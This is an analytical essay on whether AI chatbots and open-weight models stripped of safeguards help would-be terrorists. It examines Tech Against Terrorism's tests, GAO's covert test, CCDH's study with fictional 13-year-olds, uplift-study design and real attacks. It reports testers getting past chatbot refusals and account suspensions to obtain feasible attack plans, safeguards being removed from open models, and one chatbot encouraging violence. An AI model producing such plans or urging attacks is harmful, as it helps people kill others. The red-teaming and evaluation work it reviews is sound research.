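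The loss would be small for some tasks and large for others. The October requests included radicalisation, and a small model can probably write text that stirs up anger nearly as well as a large one, because such text has to be persuasive but doesn't have to be accurate. In a technical task with many steps, one error can ruin the result and a novice may not spot it, so a frontier model (one of the most capable available) would be much more useful if it didn't refuse.

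Neither a low safety score nor a demonstration measures this difference. The US House Homeland Security Committee describes a briefing at which lawmakers saw what models do without their guardrails. Representative Gabe Evans said afterwards that the models "gave answers to all of those things", including a question about how to make a nuclear bomb. That shows how readily the models answered, but not whether the answers were right. A nuclear weapon also takes material and industrial equipment that no chatbot can supply.

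The weakness of small models is only partly reassuring, because some open-weight models are larger. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that open models are widely seen as three to six months behind the leading closed ones. On that estimate, an open-weight model can do by the autumn what only closed models with safeguards could do in the spring, and someone may then remove the open model's safeguards.

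Tests of hacking skill suggest that the gap can still be substantial. In a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, cited by Hadley, the model with 2.8 trillion weights completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, against 28.5 for the best American systems. Anthropic found that the Chinese model it studied in September wrote working attacks on known flaws in web browsers in 12% of attempts. These results concern computer intrusion and can't be applied to explosives or attack planning. They do show that the leading open-weight models have serious technical ability that their developers could lose control of, and that a small model from an earlier generation mostly lacks.

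Few people also own the hardware needed to run a very large stripped model. Hadley regards this as a practical obstacle rather than a safeguard, since a company in a permissive country could host such a model and sell access to it, and customers would need only an account. But the police could seize the company's records and close it, so the service would lack the privacy of a model on a laptop.

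### Counting the stripped models

Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models for anyone to download. The site stores a model's files in a folder called a repository. In late September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories there advertising uncensored or unprotected models.

Stokel-Walker gives a much lower figure for July, when the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. The gap probably comes from different counting methods rather than a fourfold increase in two months. The July figure counts labelled models, while the other counts repositories advertised in a certain way. A single model can fill many repositories because enthusiasts post copies in different sizes and formats.

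Neither figure is a count of working stripped models, because a model advertised as uncensored may still refuse harmful requests. The publisher of one stripped model told prospective users that it still refused 7.5% of them. The figures also don't show how many people downloaded the models, or why. An attacker would need only a few good ones, and the 29,000 repositories are best read as evidence that stripped models are easy to find and that a host would struggle to remove them all.

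The researchers found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models they tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. This finding received less attention than the failure rate, but it affects how urgent the problem is. Private use leaves few traces, so the finding doesn't show that such use is rare. But it does mean that the case against stripped models so far rests on what they would do for an attacker rather than on a record of what they have done.

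Hadley said people worry about losing control of AI, but "a lot of these open models have already been broken" and nobody has noticed. He is right that developers have lost control of the copies. But in most discussions of AI risk, loss of control means that a system acts against the wishes of the people running it. A model stripped of its safeguards does what its user asks, and the danger comes from the user.

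### The argument over open release

Hadley said in July that Tech Against Terrorism was "not arguing for a ban on open models," and he has since called them one of the most valuable developments in the field. Open-weight models let a hospital or a small country run a capable system on its own machines and under its own law. But he objects that a model's release can't be undone.

In October the organisation recommended independent safety benchmarks, safeguards that are harder to remove, and limits on distributing modified models. The companies it had named objected on different grounds.

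Meta replied that its models go through safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful or illegal uses. The score of 97 supports the first point, but evaluating the model Meta released doesn't show how a version that someone else later altered will behave. The policies may deter businesses and give Meta grounds to complain about a copy that breaks them, but they will not deter someone who is planning a murder.

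Hugging Face said it regularly moderates content that violates its policies, and warned that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. Researchers have legitimate uses for stripped models. Tech Against Terrorism used them in both of its tests, and scientists who want to build guardrails that are harder to remove have to study how existing ones fail. Banning stripped models for everyone would hinder that work, though an exception for vetted researchers might avoid the problem.

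Hugging Face's existing policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or to write malicious code. In early October the company removed one stripped model that its publisher had openly marketed for cyberattacks, but it did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why similar models remained. A policy based on what a model was designed for works well when the publisher announces a harmful purpose, but the line is hard to draw for most stripped models, which have no stated purpose beyond answering whatever they are asked. The maker of one stripping tool defends them on that ground, saying the process turns a model into "an answering machine". A researcher whose work helped to make the technique possible told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

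Limits on distribution might not stop determined criminals, who could strip a model's safeguards themselves, as the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey concedes. But he sees a difference between a few people doing so and a popular website offering the stripped models to everybody. Many would-be attackers are neither skilled nor patient, and an obstacle that an expert could clear in an afternoon might stop some of them. Others would find the same files on a less scrupulous site. Nobody knows how many people fall into each group, so the benefit of such limits is uncertain. The harm to research would depend on how strict the limits are.

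The technology industry has mostly been fighting a different proposal, a ban on open-weight models. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter urging the US government not to impose one. OpenAI and Google signed later, and Perrigo noted that Anthropic had not. The companies feared a reaction to a hacking incident that month, in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during internal testing. Those models were closed and still held by their developer, so the incident was a weak reason to restrict open ones. But safety advocates worried about what would follow once open models could do the same.

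Hadley and the signatories agree about a ban, then, but differ over what a developer should have to show before publishing a model. The model's age and ability matter a great deal here. Stripped copies of Meta's small model are already in circulation, and no new rule will bring them back. Another model of similar ability would add little to what attackers can already get, even if it were just as easy to strip. The risk comes mainly from the first open-weight model to reach a new level of dangerous ability, because its release makes that ability permanently available.

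## Do independent tests find the same?

Tech Against Terrorism ran both the July pilot and the October test, so a flaw in its methods could affect both. Most models in the pilot were open-weight, whereas the most popular chatbots run on closed models. Two other organisations have tested the chatbots that most people use. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, tested four of them in spring 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, had tested ten with CNN a few months earlier.

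### The US government's covert test

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security and damage the economy. She received GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in October, a month before its public release on 18 November.

GAO chose two scenarios after talking to experts. In one, an attacker wants to build an improvised bomb and cause mass casualties. In the other, an attacker wants to damage the electricity grid and cause economic harm. GAO identified ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the four most popular AI platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. Investigators ran one test on each platform. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

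Because the investigation was secret, no company could tighten its safeguards for it. The investigators also faced the same account checks as ordinary customers, which the July pilot did not measure.

All four platforms produced what GAO calls "feasible information" for planning and carrying out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every plan included a method and a location, and three of the four included a time. GAO notes that how long this takes could vary with the subject and the user's experience, and its testers were professional investigators.

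### Did the safeguards fail?

GAO's prompts triggered the safeguards in every test. The platforms denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators then got past those safeguards with techniques that GAO describes as common. GAO's summary table lists these three responses in a single row, although some hinder an attacker much more than others. An attacker loses a few seconds when a request is denied, but he may lose the whole conversation if his account is suspended, and the suspension gives the company a reason to find out who he is.

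News outlets described the outcome differently. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), an AI-written comparison of the coverage, traces the difference to GAO itself. GAO's written report describes safeguards that activated before investigators got around them, while Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said the safeguards "failed".

Both descriptions are fair, because a system can detect misuse without stopping it. With a closed model, detection can still help afterwards, because the provider can ban the user or call the police. A test that lasts less than 12 hours leaves staff little time to review a suspicious account, so GAO's results are much better evidence about prevention than about what detection might have led to.

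Walsh also described a discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 prompts that GAO had submitted. The company said that its platform gave benign answers to a third of them, refused a third, and redirected a third towards something less harmful. That count includes no harmful answers, yet Walsh said that his team "got the nefarious information that we were after". The company may have rounded its figures and so left out several harmful answers, or it may have classed as benign some answers that GAO found useful. In either case, a benchmark that reported only the average would have given this platform a good score.

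### How GAO checked the plans

The July pilot's weakest point is that Tech Against Terrorism did not explain who graded the answers, or how. GAO was more open, saying it checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One of the experts was the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Walsh said the experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the attacks on the grid would have an effect.

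The experts also helped GAO decide which parts of the plans it could safely test. For the rest, the finding that the plans were viable depends on expert opinion. A bomb squad commander's opinion is good evidence about a bomb, but weaker than a test.

The plans also contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the investigators found roads in the wrong places in one case and a physical obstacle in another. A careful attacker who visited the site would notice such errors, but a novice who trusted the chatbot might miss them, and his attack could fail as a result. "Viable" is therefore best understood to mean that a competent person could correct the plan and use it.

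### What GAO withheld, and how the companies replied

GAO randomly labeled the platforms A to D and did not reveal which one produced which plan. It also withheld its prompts and the technical details, but shared its findings with the companies on request.

Withholding the details is easy to justify, because a published attack plan would help the people GAO was warning about. Withholding the platforms' names is more debatable. If GAO had published them, attackers would have learned which service to try for which kind of attack, and readers would have been tempted to rank the platforms on four single runs. But without the names, outsiders can't hold any one company to account for its result or repeat the test after the company announces a fix.

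All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release. These claims are plausible, because developers do revise their safeguards with new models, but GAO would have to repeat the covert test to confirm them.

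Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave the most detailed reply quoted in the press. It did not dispute that a determined and dishonest tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and it said it took the finding seriously. It also said it could not verify GAO's results, and it objected to the comparison between models. That objection is sound, because the result for a platform that produced a bomb plan doesn't show how it would have handled the scenario of an attack on the grid, and vice versa.

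According to FedScoop, Anthropic also said it assumes that attackers can get past any one safeguard, so it uses several layers. How much the layers help depends on whether they fail on the same requests. If three layers each stop 90% of harmful requests, one in 1,000 gets through when the layers fail independently, but one in ten gets through when anything that passes the first layer also passes the other two. GAO tested whole services, so its investigators got past every layer active during the tests. They did not test slower ones, such as a later review of the account.

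### Ten chatbots and a fictional 13-year-old

CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025, and CCDH published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. The researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

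The fictional boys signalled an interest in violence in 18 scenarios. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the scenarios reflected real kinds of attack in the United States and the European Union, including school shootings and knife attacks. The tests produced more than 700 responses, with 72 from each chatbot, an average of four per scenario.

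Eight of the ten chatbots assisted the user in more than half of their responses, with advice on places to attack or weapons to use, according to the news story *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. The title quotes DeepSeek's sign-off in a conversation about choosing a gun. CCDH's own summary, which beSpacific posted under the title *Killer Apps*, describes the eight as "regularly willing" to assist. If each of the eight assisted in at least 37 of its 72 responses, together they gave at least 296 helpful responses. That would be about 41% of the responses from all ten chatbots, even if the other two never helped.

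Claude and My AI refused most of the time. Claude had the best record, refusing 49 of its 72 requests (68%), but it still did not refuse about a third of them. Engadget reports that Claude was also the only chatbot that "reliably discouraged" the would-be attacker. CCDH was right to look at discouragement as well as refusal, because a chatbot can decline to recommend a weapon without trying to talk a troubled boy out of using one.

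CCDH called Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, "uniquely unsafe" because it was the only chatbot in the study that encouraged violence outright. The July pilot was not designed to detect this kind of harm. An answer that urges a user to attack someone but gives no useful information would not count as usable uplift, although the encouragement might matter more to some users than any information.

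Several of the companies replied that they had made their chatbots safer since the tests. Like the replies to GAO, this is a fair point, but it doesn't contradict the findings, which describe the chatbots as they were at the end of 2025.

Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the study as limited in scope and statistical rigour. With 72 responses, the margin of error for Claude's refusal rate is about 11 percentage points, or more if answers within the same scenario tend to agree. That is too imprecise to rank chatbots with similar scores. It does not undermine the main result, because if the chatbots normally refused, it is very unlikely that all eight would have helped in more than half of their responses by chance.

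A bigger limitation is the low bar for "assistance". An answer could count as assistance without giving any uplift, because advice about a place or a weapon may contain only what a map or a shop's website would show. *Killer Apps* is much better evidence about disposition, meaning whether a model will help someone who has talked about violence, than about uplift. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to a boy who has just talked about stabbing his classmates has done something badly wrong, even though the shop next door sells the same knife.

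### How the designs compare

The July pilot, the GAO test and *Killer Apps* differ in almost every part of their design.

| | July pilot | GAO's covert test | *Killer Apps* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Testers who gave a harmful purpose, a research purpose or none | Government investigators working covertly | Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys interested in violence |
| How persistently | One prompt, with no second attempt | Up to 12 hours, with more than 300 prompts in one company's account | About four responses per scenario |
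| What counted as help | An answer that went beyond what a web search easily finds | A feasible attack plan, which GAO checked with experts | Advice on places to attack or weapons to use |
| Number of trials | Nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models | Four runs, one per platform | More than 700 responses from ten chatbots |
| Comparison without AI | Graders' judgement only | None described | None described |

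These differences explain why the results seem to conflict. In the July pilot, models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose. In *Killer Apps*, most of the chatbots helped more than half the time, even though the user had signalled an interest in violence and the account belonged to a child.

Much of the gap is probably due to the lower bar for assistance in *Killer Apps*, which would count plenty of ordinary advice that the pilot would not. The way the user revealed his intentions may matter as well, since a harmful purpose is easier to recognise when the request states it than when the user hints at violence early on and later asks an ordinary-sounding question. The chatbots in *Killer Apps* were also some months older than the models in the pilot, and the developers may have improved their guardrails in between. The published results can't separate these causes.

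None of the organisations had a comparison group attempt the same task without AI. This matters most for GAO's test, because GAO acknowledges in its summary of *Artificial Intelligence* that the information in the plans was not new.

### Why Claude can rank among the safest and still produce a plan

Claude shared the top of the July ranking with Falcon3 and had the best record in *Killer Apps*. These results are compatible with GAO's test, where Claude was one of the four platforms and so produced one of the four plans.

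A high rank shows only that other models did worse, so even the top-ranked model may do badly. A benchmark such as the July pilot measures how a model responds on average to one attempt, whereas GAO measured what a person could get by persisting.

A model can look very safe in a single-shot test and still be likely to answer every question an attack plan requires if each is asked many times. Suppose that a plan needs usable answers to five different questions, and that a model gives a usable answer to 5% of prompts, compared with the July average of about a third. If an investigator tries each question 60 times, for a total of 300 prompts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one usable answer to a given question is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The chance of getting all five is about 0.95⁵, or a little under 80%.

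If the model gave a usable answer to only 1% of prompts, the chance of completing the plan would drop to about 2%. So an improvement from 95% to 99% safe answers, which would barely change the July ranking, could take a persistent user from probably getting the plan to almost certainly not getting it. The pilot's margin of error was at least 10 percentage points for a typical model, so it is a poor guide to how well any model at the top of its ranking would resist a persistent user.

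Real attempts are not independent, so the calculated chance of success could be too high or too low. A model that has refused a request may keep refusing it, which would make persistence less effective than calculated, and a suspended account would slow the user down. But people learn from refusals, so an investigator's fiftieth attempt may be much better than his first. The calculation illustrates how repeated attempts can have a high chance of eventual success even when the rate of harmful answers is low, but it is not an estimate for Claude.

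The name "Claude" also covers a series of models. CCDH tested the version available in late 2025, GAO did the same in spring 2026, and Tech Against Terrorism ran its pilot around the middle of 2026. Changes to the model or its safeguards could explain some of the difference between the results, though the effect of persistence would be enough to explain it.

### What the agreement supports

The tests all found that popular chatbots, with their guardrails in place, gave content that testers considered useful for planning an attack. Together, the studies support this conclusion more strongly than any one does alone, because they have different weaknesses. Unexplained grading might have inflated the July figures, but outside experts checked GAO's plans. GAO's investigators might have succeeded because of their skill, but the fictional boys in *Killer Apps* needed no special skill. *Killer Apps*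 set a low bar, but GAO set a high one.

In the two outside tests, GAO and CCDH got help from most or all of the mainstream chatbots they tried, so better control of open-weight and stripped models would not be enough to solve the problem. The results also remove one doubt about the July pilot, whose mostly open-weight sample might have made mainstream chatbots look worse than they are.

All of the tests share some weaknesses that agreement between them can't correct. In each case the testers looked for failures, played the attacker themselves and decided what counted as help. An advocacy group or a non-profit that offers testing services also gets more attention for an alarming result than a dull one. This matters less for GAO, which was answering a request from a member of Congress and had no product to offer the companies.

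The tests found different rates because they measured different things. The July figure was a third of answers, the *Killer Apps* figure was more than half of responses for most chatbots, and the GAO figure was four runs out of four. These figures can't be averaged or put in order to show a trend.

The results also suggest that guardrails can help. Claude refused most such requests in *Killer Apps*, which shows that a popular chatbot can do so and that the much poorer results of other chatbots in the study were not inevitable. GAO's investigators also needed some effort to get their plans, and an impulsive attacker who gave up at the first refusal would have gotten less.

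### What one run per platform cannot show

The Stochastic Parrot notes that GAO describes its own sample as not statistically significant. Four runs still support some conclusions, and we can work out roughly which ones.

A single successful run shows very little about how often a platform will produce an attack plan. A platform that does so in only one run out of 20 still has a 5% chance of producing one in a one-run test, so a single success can't rule out a rate that low. It is also consistent with a platform that produces a plan every time. One successful run therefore supports the conclusion that a platform can produce an attack plan, but not that it usually does.

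The four results are more informative together. For four successes in a row to happen even one time in 20, the platforms' average success rate would have to be at least 47%. So investigators like GAO's could probably have got a plan from these platforms about half the time or more in spring 2026, at least in scenarios like the two that GAO chose. This is a serious finding even without knowing which platform was which.

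GAO tested each platform on only one scenario, so even someone who knew which platform each letter stood for could not tell whether a weak response came from the platform or the subject. In the July pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives and a much smaller share on some other subjects, which suggests that the subject matters a great deal. GAO did assign the scenarios at random, which prevented the investigators from giving each platform the task it was likely to handle worst.

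One run also can't show how much luck was involved, or how the result would change with a less experienced user. GAO could find out by repeating the test. Testing each of the four platforms ten times in each of the two scenarios would make 80 runs. At up to 12 hours each, they would take at most 960 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. If a platform produced a plan in all ten runs of a scenario, its true success rate there would probably be above 74%. To distinguish reliably between a platform that produces a plan 90% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time, GAO would need about 30 runs on each.

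## Does the help go beyond a web search?

None of the tests so far had a comparison group working without AI, so they can't rule out the old objection that a chatbot repeating bomb-making manuals gives an attacker nothing he couldn't have found with a search engine. Such manuals were online long before ChatGPT.

Instructions are also only a small part of an attack. The attacker has to obtain materials without alarming the seller, do unfamiliar manual work, keep the plan secret and then go through with it. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, notes that untrained people frequently fail at this stage because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and terrorists keep using such methods because they work. If lack of knowledge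 seldom stopped attackers, better instructions will not lead to many more successful attacks.

The argument about materials, skill and nerve is hard to answer, but the one about public information is weaker, because a novice may be unable to use information that anyone can find. Search results mix sound instructions with useless ones, and a novice can't tell them apart. Someone who picked out the right page would help him a great deal without telling him anything secret.

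### The pilot's search comparison

According to Hadley, testers in the July pilot ran automated web searches for each prompt to collect what a competent person could have found in public sources in a similar time. Graders then scored how far the model's answer went beyond that material. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the method also called for an accuracy check.

Nine of the 15 models that gave at least one CBRNE answer beyond the public material also gave accurate content that an attacker could act on. If those nine included the two stripped models, the other seven were 28% of the 25 models with guardrails.

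We can infer little about how often models crossed the threshold from the number that did so at least once. Suppose that 20 of the 92 or so prompts each model faced were about CBRNE weapons. If all 27 models were equally likely to cross the threshold, and did so in only 4% of their answers on these weapons, about 15 of them would cross it at least once. The published count would be the same if 15 models crossed it every time and the other 12 never did, but then 56% of the answers on these weapons would cross it.

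The result also depends on how good the automated search was. A program can read hundreds of pages in minutes, so it may have found more than a person would, which would make the uplift figures too low. But it may have missed sources that people rely on. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with or without chatbots, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A search that collected only text would have missed the videos and made the models look more useful than they were.

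A web search without AI is also getting harder to define. Google now shows AI-written summaries with its results, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had to require participants in the group without AI to avoid those summaries. If that group uses them, the study is partly comparing one AI system with another.

Tech Against Terrorism counted help that went beyond what a search "easily" finds, so an answer could qualify by saving someone an hour of searching. The headline figure therefore doesn't mean that a third of the answers contained information that isn't on the web.

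### Hours instead of weeks

The information in the plans GAO obtained wasn't new, but the agency said the chatbots had put it together in hours rather than weeks or months.

GAO does not describe a timed comparison, so "weeks or months" is probably an estimate. It may also compare calendar time with working time. Each chatbot produced its plan within a 12-hour limit, and three weeks contain 504 hours, which is 42 times as long. But someone who does two hours of research every evening works only 42 hours in three weeks, so the chatbot would have cut the work by a factor of 3.5.

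Faster research shortens only one stage of a plot. If a plot takes 12 weeks and research takes three of them, cutting the research to a day shortens the whole plot by about a quarter. That still matters, because the police have less time to notice the attacker and he has less time to change his mind.

### Four kinds of uplift

A chatbot could give attackers new knowledge, save them time, correct their mistakes or encourage them. A comparison with a web search detects only some of these kinds of help.

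| Kind of uplift | Example for an amateur boat builder | Would a search comparison detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | The chatbot supplies a technique he could not have found | Yes, if the search is thorough |
| Speed | He learns in an evening what would have taken a month of reading | Partly, depending on the time allowed for the search |
| Correction of errors | He describes his design and learns that the keel is too light | Not unless the testers give the model a plan to review |
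| Encouragement | The replies keep him going when he would have given up | No |

The evidence that AI models provide new knowledge is the weakest. GAO reported none, and an answer could pass the pilot's threshold without containing new knowledge. There is better evidence that they save time, including GAO's estimate and Hong and colleagues' finding that novices with chatbots succeeded at one laboratory task about six days sooner than those without.

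Correcting mistakes could matter more than either, because one mistake can ruin a technical plan and a conventional search engine can't review the plan. The pilot used single questions, which are a poor test of this. Models also make mistakes, as they did in GAO's plans, so a novice who relies on a model could end up with a worse plan.

Encouragement from a chatbot is better compared with encouragement from a friend or an online forum than with a web search. CSIS warns that chatbots can validate a person's grievances, reduce their uncertainty and keep them engaged over long periods. This weakens the original objection, which assumes that text can't give someone the nerve to attack. A boy planning a stabbing needs no technical help, but a reply that takes his plan seriously might affect whether he acts. CSIS also cautions that most isolated people never become terrorists and that extremist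 content rarely leads to violence by itself. Any effect is therefore probably concentrated among a few people who are already close to violence.

### Efficiency or transformation?

In May 2026 Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, argued that generative AI can make terrorists more efficient, but that there is little evidence that it transforms what they can do.

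The researchers judge a technology by its capability, its availability and the effect it achieves. Chatbots score well on availability because they are cheap and widespread. On capability, the researchers see clear gains in producing propaganda and researching targets, although terrorists could already research targets from a laptop. They find little evidence that anyone has used a chatbot to develop a new method of attack, or that a chatbot can automate radicalisation. They also doubt that more propaganda will have much effect, because people have limited attention and often resist persuasion.

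Past predictions give the three researchers good reason for doubt. Political leaders warned that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction, and later that they would launch devastating cyberattacks. The researchers say that nobody can yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Terrorists meanwhile turned to knives and vehicles. CSIS, quoting the researchers, likewise expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

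Their account of what terrorists prefer is persuasive. The lack of evidence for a larger effect is less reassuring, because few people have looked for any. The researchers cite a review of 28 studies on AI and terrorism, only one of which considered, in passing, how better access to information might help terrorists. They also wrote before the July pilot and GAO's report came out. A big enough gain in efficiency can also be transformative, because if one person can do in a weekend what used to take a group several months, more people can attempt it.

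Hadley agrees with nearly all of their reasoning but thinks it should make people more worried. He argues that small gains add up for someone who is radicalising alone. Over a long exchange, a chatbot might correct a misunderstanding, refine an idea and settle a doubt, even if no single one of these would be decisive.

Small gains at each stage can compound in this way. Suppose a plot has five stages and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting through each, so his overall chance of success is about 8%. Raising each chance to 66% would raise his overall chance to about 12.5%, a relative increase of about 60%. But this assumes that the chatbot helps at every stage. If it helped with only two of the five, his overall chance would be about 9%. Bad advice would lower his chance through the same compounding, and Hadley does not measure which effect is larger.

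He also argues that terrorists like cheap and simple tools, and that a stripped frontier model on private hardware would be close to ideal for them because it would be cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect. He is right that it would be hard to detect, but no current model has all of these qualities. Terrorists also value reliability, which the small stripped models lack, and the largest ones are too big for a home computer. His argument will get stronger as the models that fit on a home computer improve.

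CSIS expects "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", and both sides could probably accept that. They disagree about how much difference that increase would make, and nobody has measured it.

### How to measure uplift directly

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment with three conditions: people attempt a task with search engines and other ordinary tools, the AI attempts it alone, and people attempt it with the AI's help. Uplift is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, so a ratio of one means the AI made no difference. The July pilot resembled the AI-only condition and used an automated search in place of the people working without AI.

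Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they need a harmless task that calls for similar skills. For a conventional attack, they might ask novices to plan an outdoor event in an unfamiliar city, on a small budget and without certain people finding out. They would assign the novices to the groups at random, so that the groups were alike on average. Professional event planners would then grade the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. This would test research, logistics and discretion, though not chemistry or the willingness to kill. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend first checking that results on a harmless task predict results on similar ones.

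Such an experiment detects large effects much more easily than small ones, so it is most likely to miss the small gains that worry Hadley. Suppose that 5% of people succeed without AI. By the standard formula, researchers would need just under 80 people in each group for a 95% chance of detecting an increase to 25%. They would need about 2,400 in each for the same chance of detecting an increase to 7.5%.

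### What the closest studies found

The study that comes closest to answering this question covers CBRN weapons rather than conventional attacks. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 people without specialist expertise write attack plans. One group used a pre-release AI model from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third planned with the search engine and then revised its plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

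The researchers counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if at least one measure of a plan's quality improved by 10% of its scale or more, the improvement was statistically significant, and this held for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and they no longer did when the researchers retested the model with added safeguards.

The model often sounded like an expert even where it gave no material uplift. For chemical weapons, raters scored its instruction at expert level or above 69% of the time, yet the plans didn't meet the standard. This is a reason to be cautious about the July pilot, whose graders judged the models' answers rather than what people could do with them.

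The study may also have missed some real effects, because Gupta and colleagues applied a strict statistical correction to account for testing many measures at once. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks. The figures for revised plans may instead overstate the model's help. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

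Hong and colleagues tested practical skill rather than planning. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do eight weeks of biology tasks using the internet alone or with chatbots. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

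The gain can be much larger when people do the whole task on a computer. Gupta and colleagues, in their table of earlier studies, list a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy for the novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Someone planning a conventional attack can do the research on a computer but has to obtain materials and act in the physical world.

No published study appears to have made this kind of comparison for bombings, shootings or stabbings. The CBRN results are a poor substitute, because Gupta and colleagues used the same model and method for four kinds of weapon and found material uplift for only one.

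## Have real attackers been helped by AI?

No published trial has measured how much AI helps people plan bombings, shootings or stabbings, so the best evidence comes from real plots. Tech Against Terrorism said in its July press release that its incident tracker had documented more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as "an operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were "linked to more than 70 deaths".

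### What "linked" establishes

The press release doesn't list the cases behind the 70 deaths linked to AI or give a rule for including them, so readers can't tell how many of those deaths AI caused. A death could count as linked because the killer had asked a chatbot about the attack, because the chatbot gave him a useful answer, or because he could not have carried out the attack without that answer. Only the last would make the chatbot a cause of the death in the usual sense.

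An attack can be linked to AI without public evidence that AI helped the attacker. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public register of harms involving AI, lists an attempted stabbing at a police station in Tira, Israel, on 5 March 2025. Prosecutors reportedly alleged that the attacker had consulted ChatGPT about possible attacks. They charged him in a juvenile court with attempted aggravated assault as an act of terror. According to the entry, public reporting does not establish what ChatGPT replied or whether its replies materially helped him.

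A few very deadly attacks probably also account for most of the deaths. More than 70 deaths in some 30 cases is an average of more than two, but in several of the best-known cases nobody died, apart from the attacker in one of them. If a chatbot turned out to have contributed nothing to two or three of the deadliest attacks, the number of linked deaths could fall sharply, while the number of cases would hardly change.

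Tech Against Terrorism describes the cases as "terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence", so its count can include attacks that aren't terrorism. Terrorists have a political, religious or other ideological aim, while a school shooter may have only a personal grievance. The difference matters little to a developer who wants its chatbot to refuse to help either, but a count that mixes them can't show how far terrorist groups have taken up AI. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, reviewed three early cases of offline violence for the research network GNET and thought it unclear whether at least two were terrorism.

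Any count of this kind will also rise as more people use chatbots. If the share of would-be attackers who routinely look things up with a chatbot grew from two in ten to four in ten in a year, the number of AI-linked plots would double. This would happen even if the total number of plots stayed the same and the chatbots' answers were no better than a search engine's. Wells, a security consultant who used to head research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, expected AI to turn up more often in investigations for this reason. He warned that separating real innovation from terrorists using AI as everyone else does would take careful analysis.

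### What the individual cases show

The Las Vegas explosion of 1 January 2025 is one of the best-documented cases, because the police released the ChatGPT logs of the attacker, who died by suicide in the blast. The logs are good evidence that he used the chatbot while preparing. According to the AI Incident Database, they indicate that he turned to it throughout the morning and early afternoon of 27 December 2024, five days before the explosion.

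It is much less clear that the chatbot mattered. The database's editors use a "but-for" test to decide whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. They judged ChatGPT's role in Las Vegas secondary, but indexed the case because it was one of the first prominent events of its kind. So even the case that includes the attacker's own conversations with ChatGPT does not show that he needed its help.

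The 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had used generative AI to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack, according to Wells. A manifesto may bring an attack more attention, but it doesn't make a stabbing easier, and a stabbing takes little technical knowledge. If AI made a difference, it was more likely to his state of mind. The published accounts don't establish whether working on a justification with a program that always replies hardened his resolve, or whether he would have written much the same thing alone and acted on the same day.

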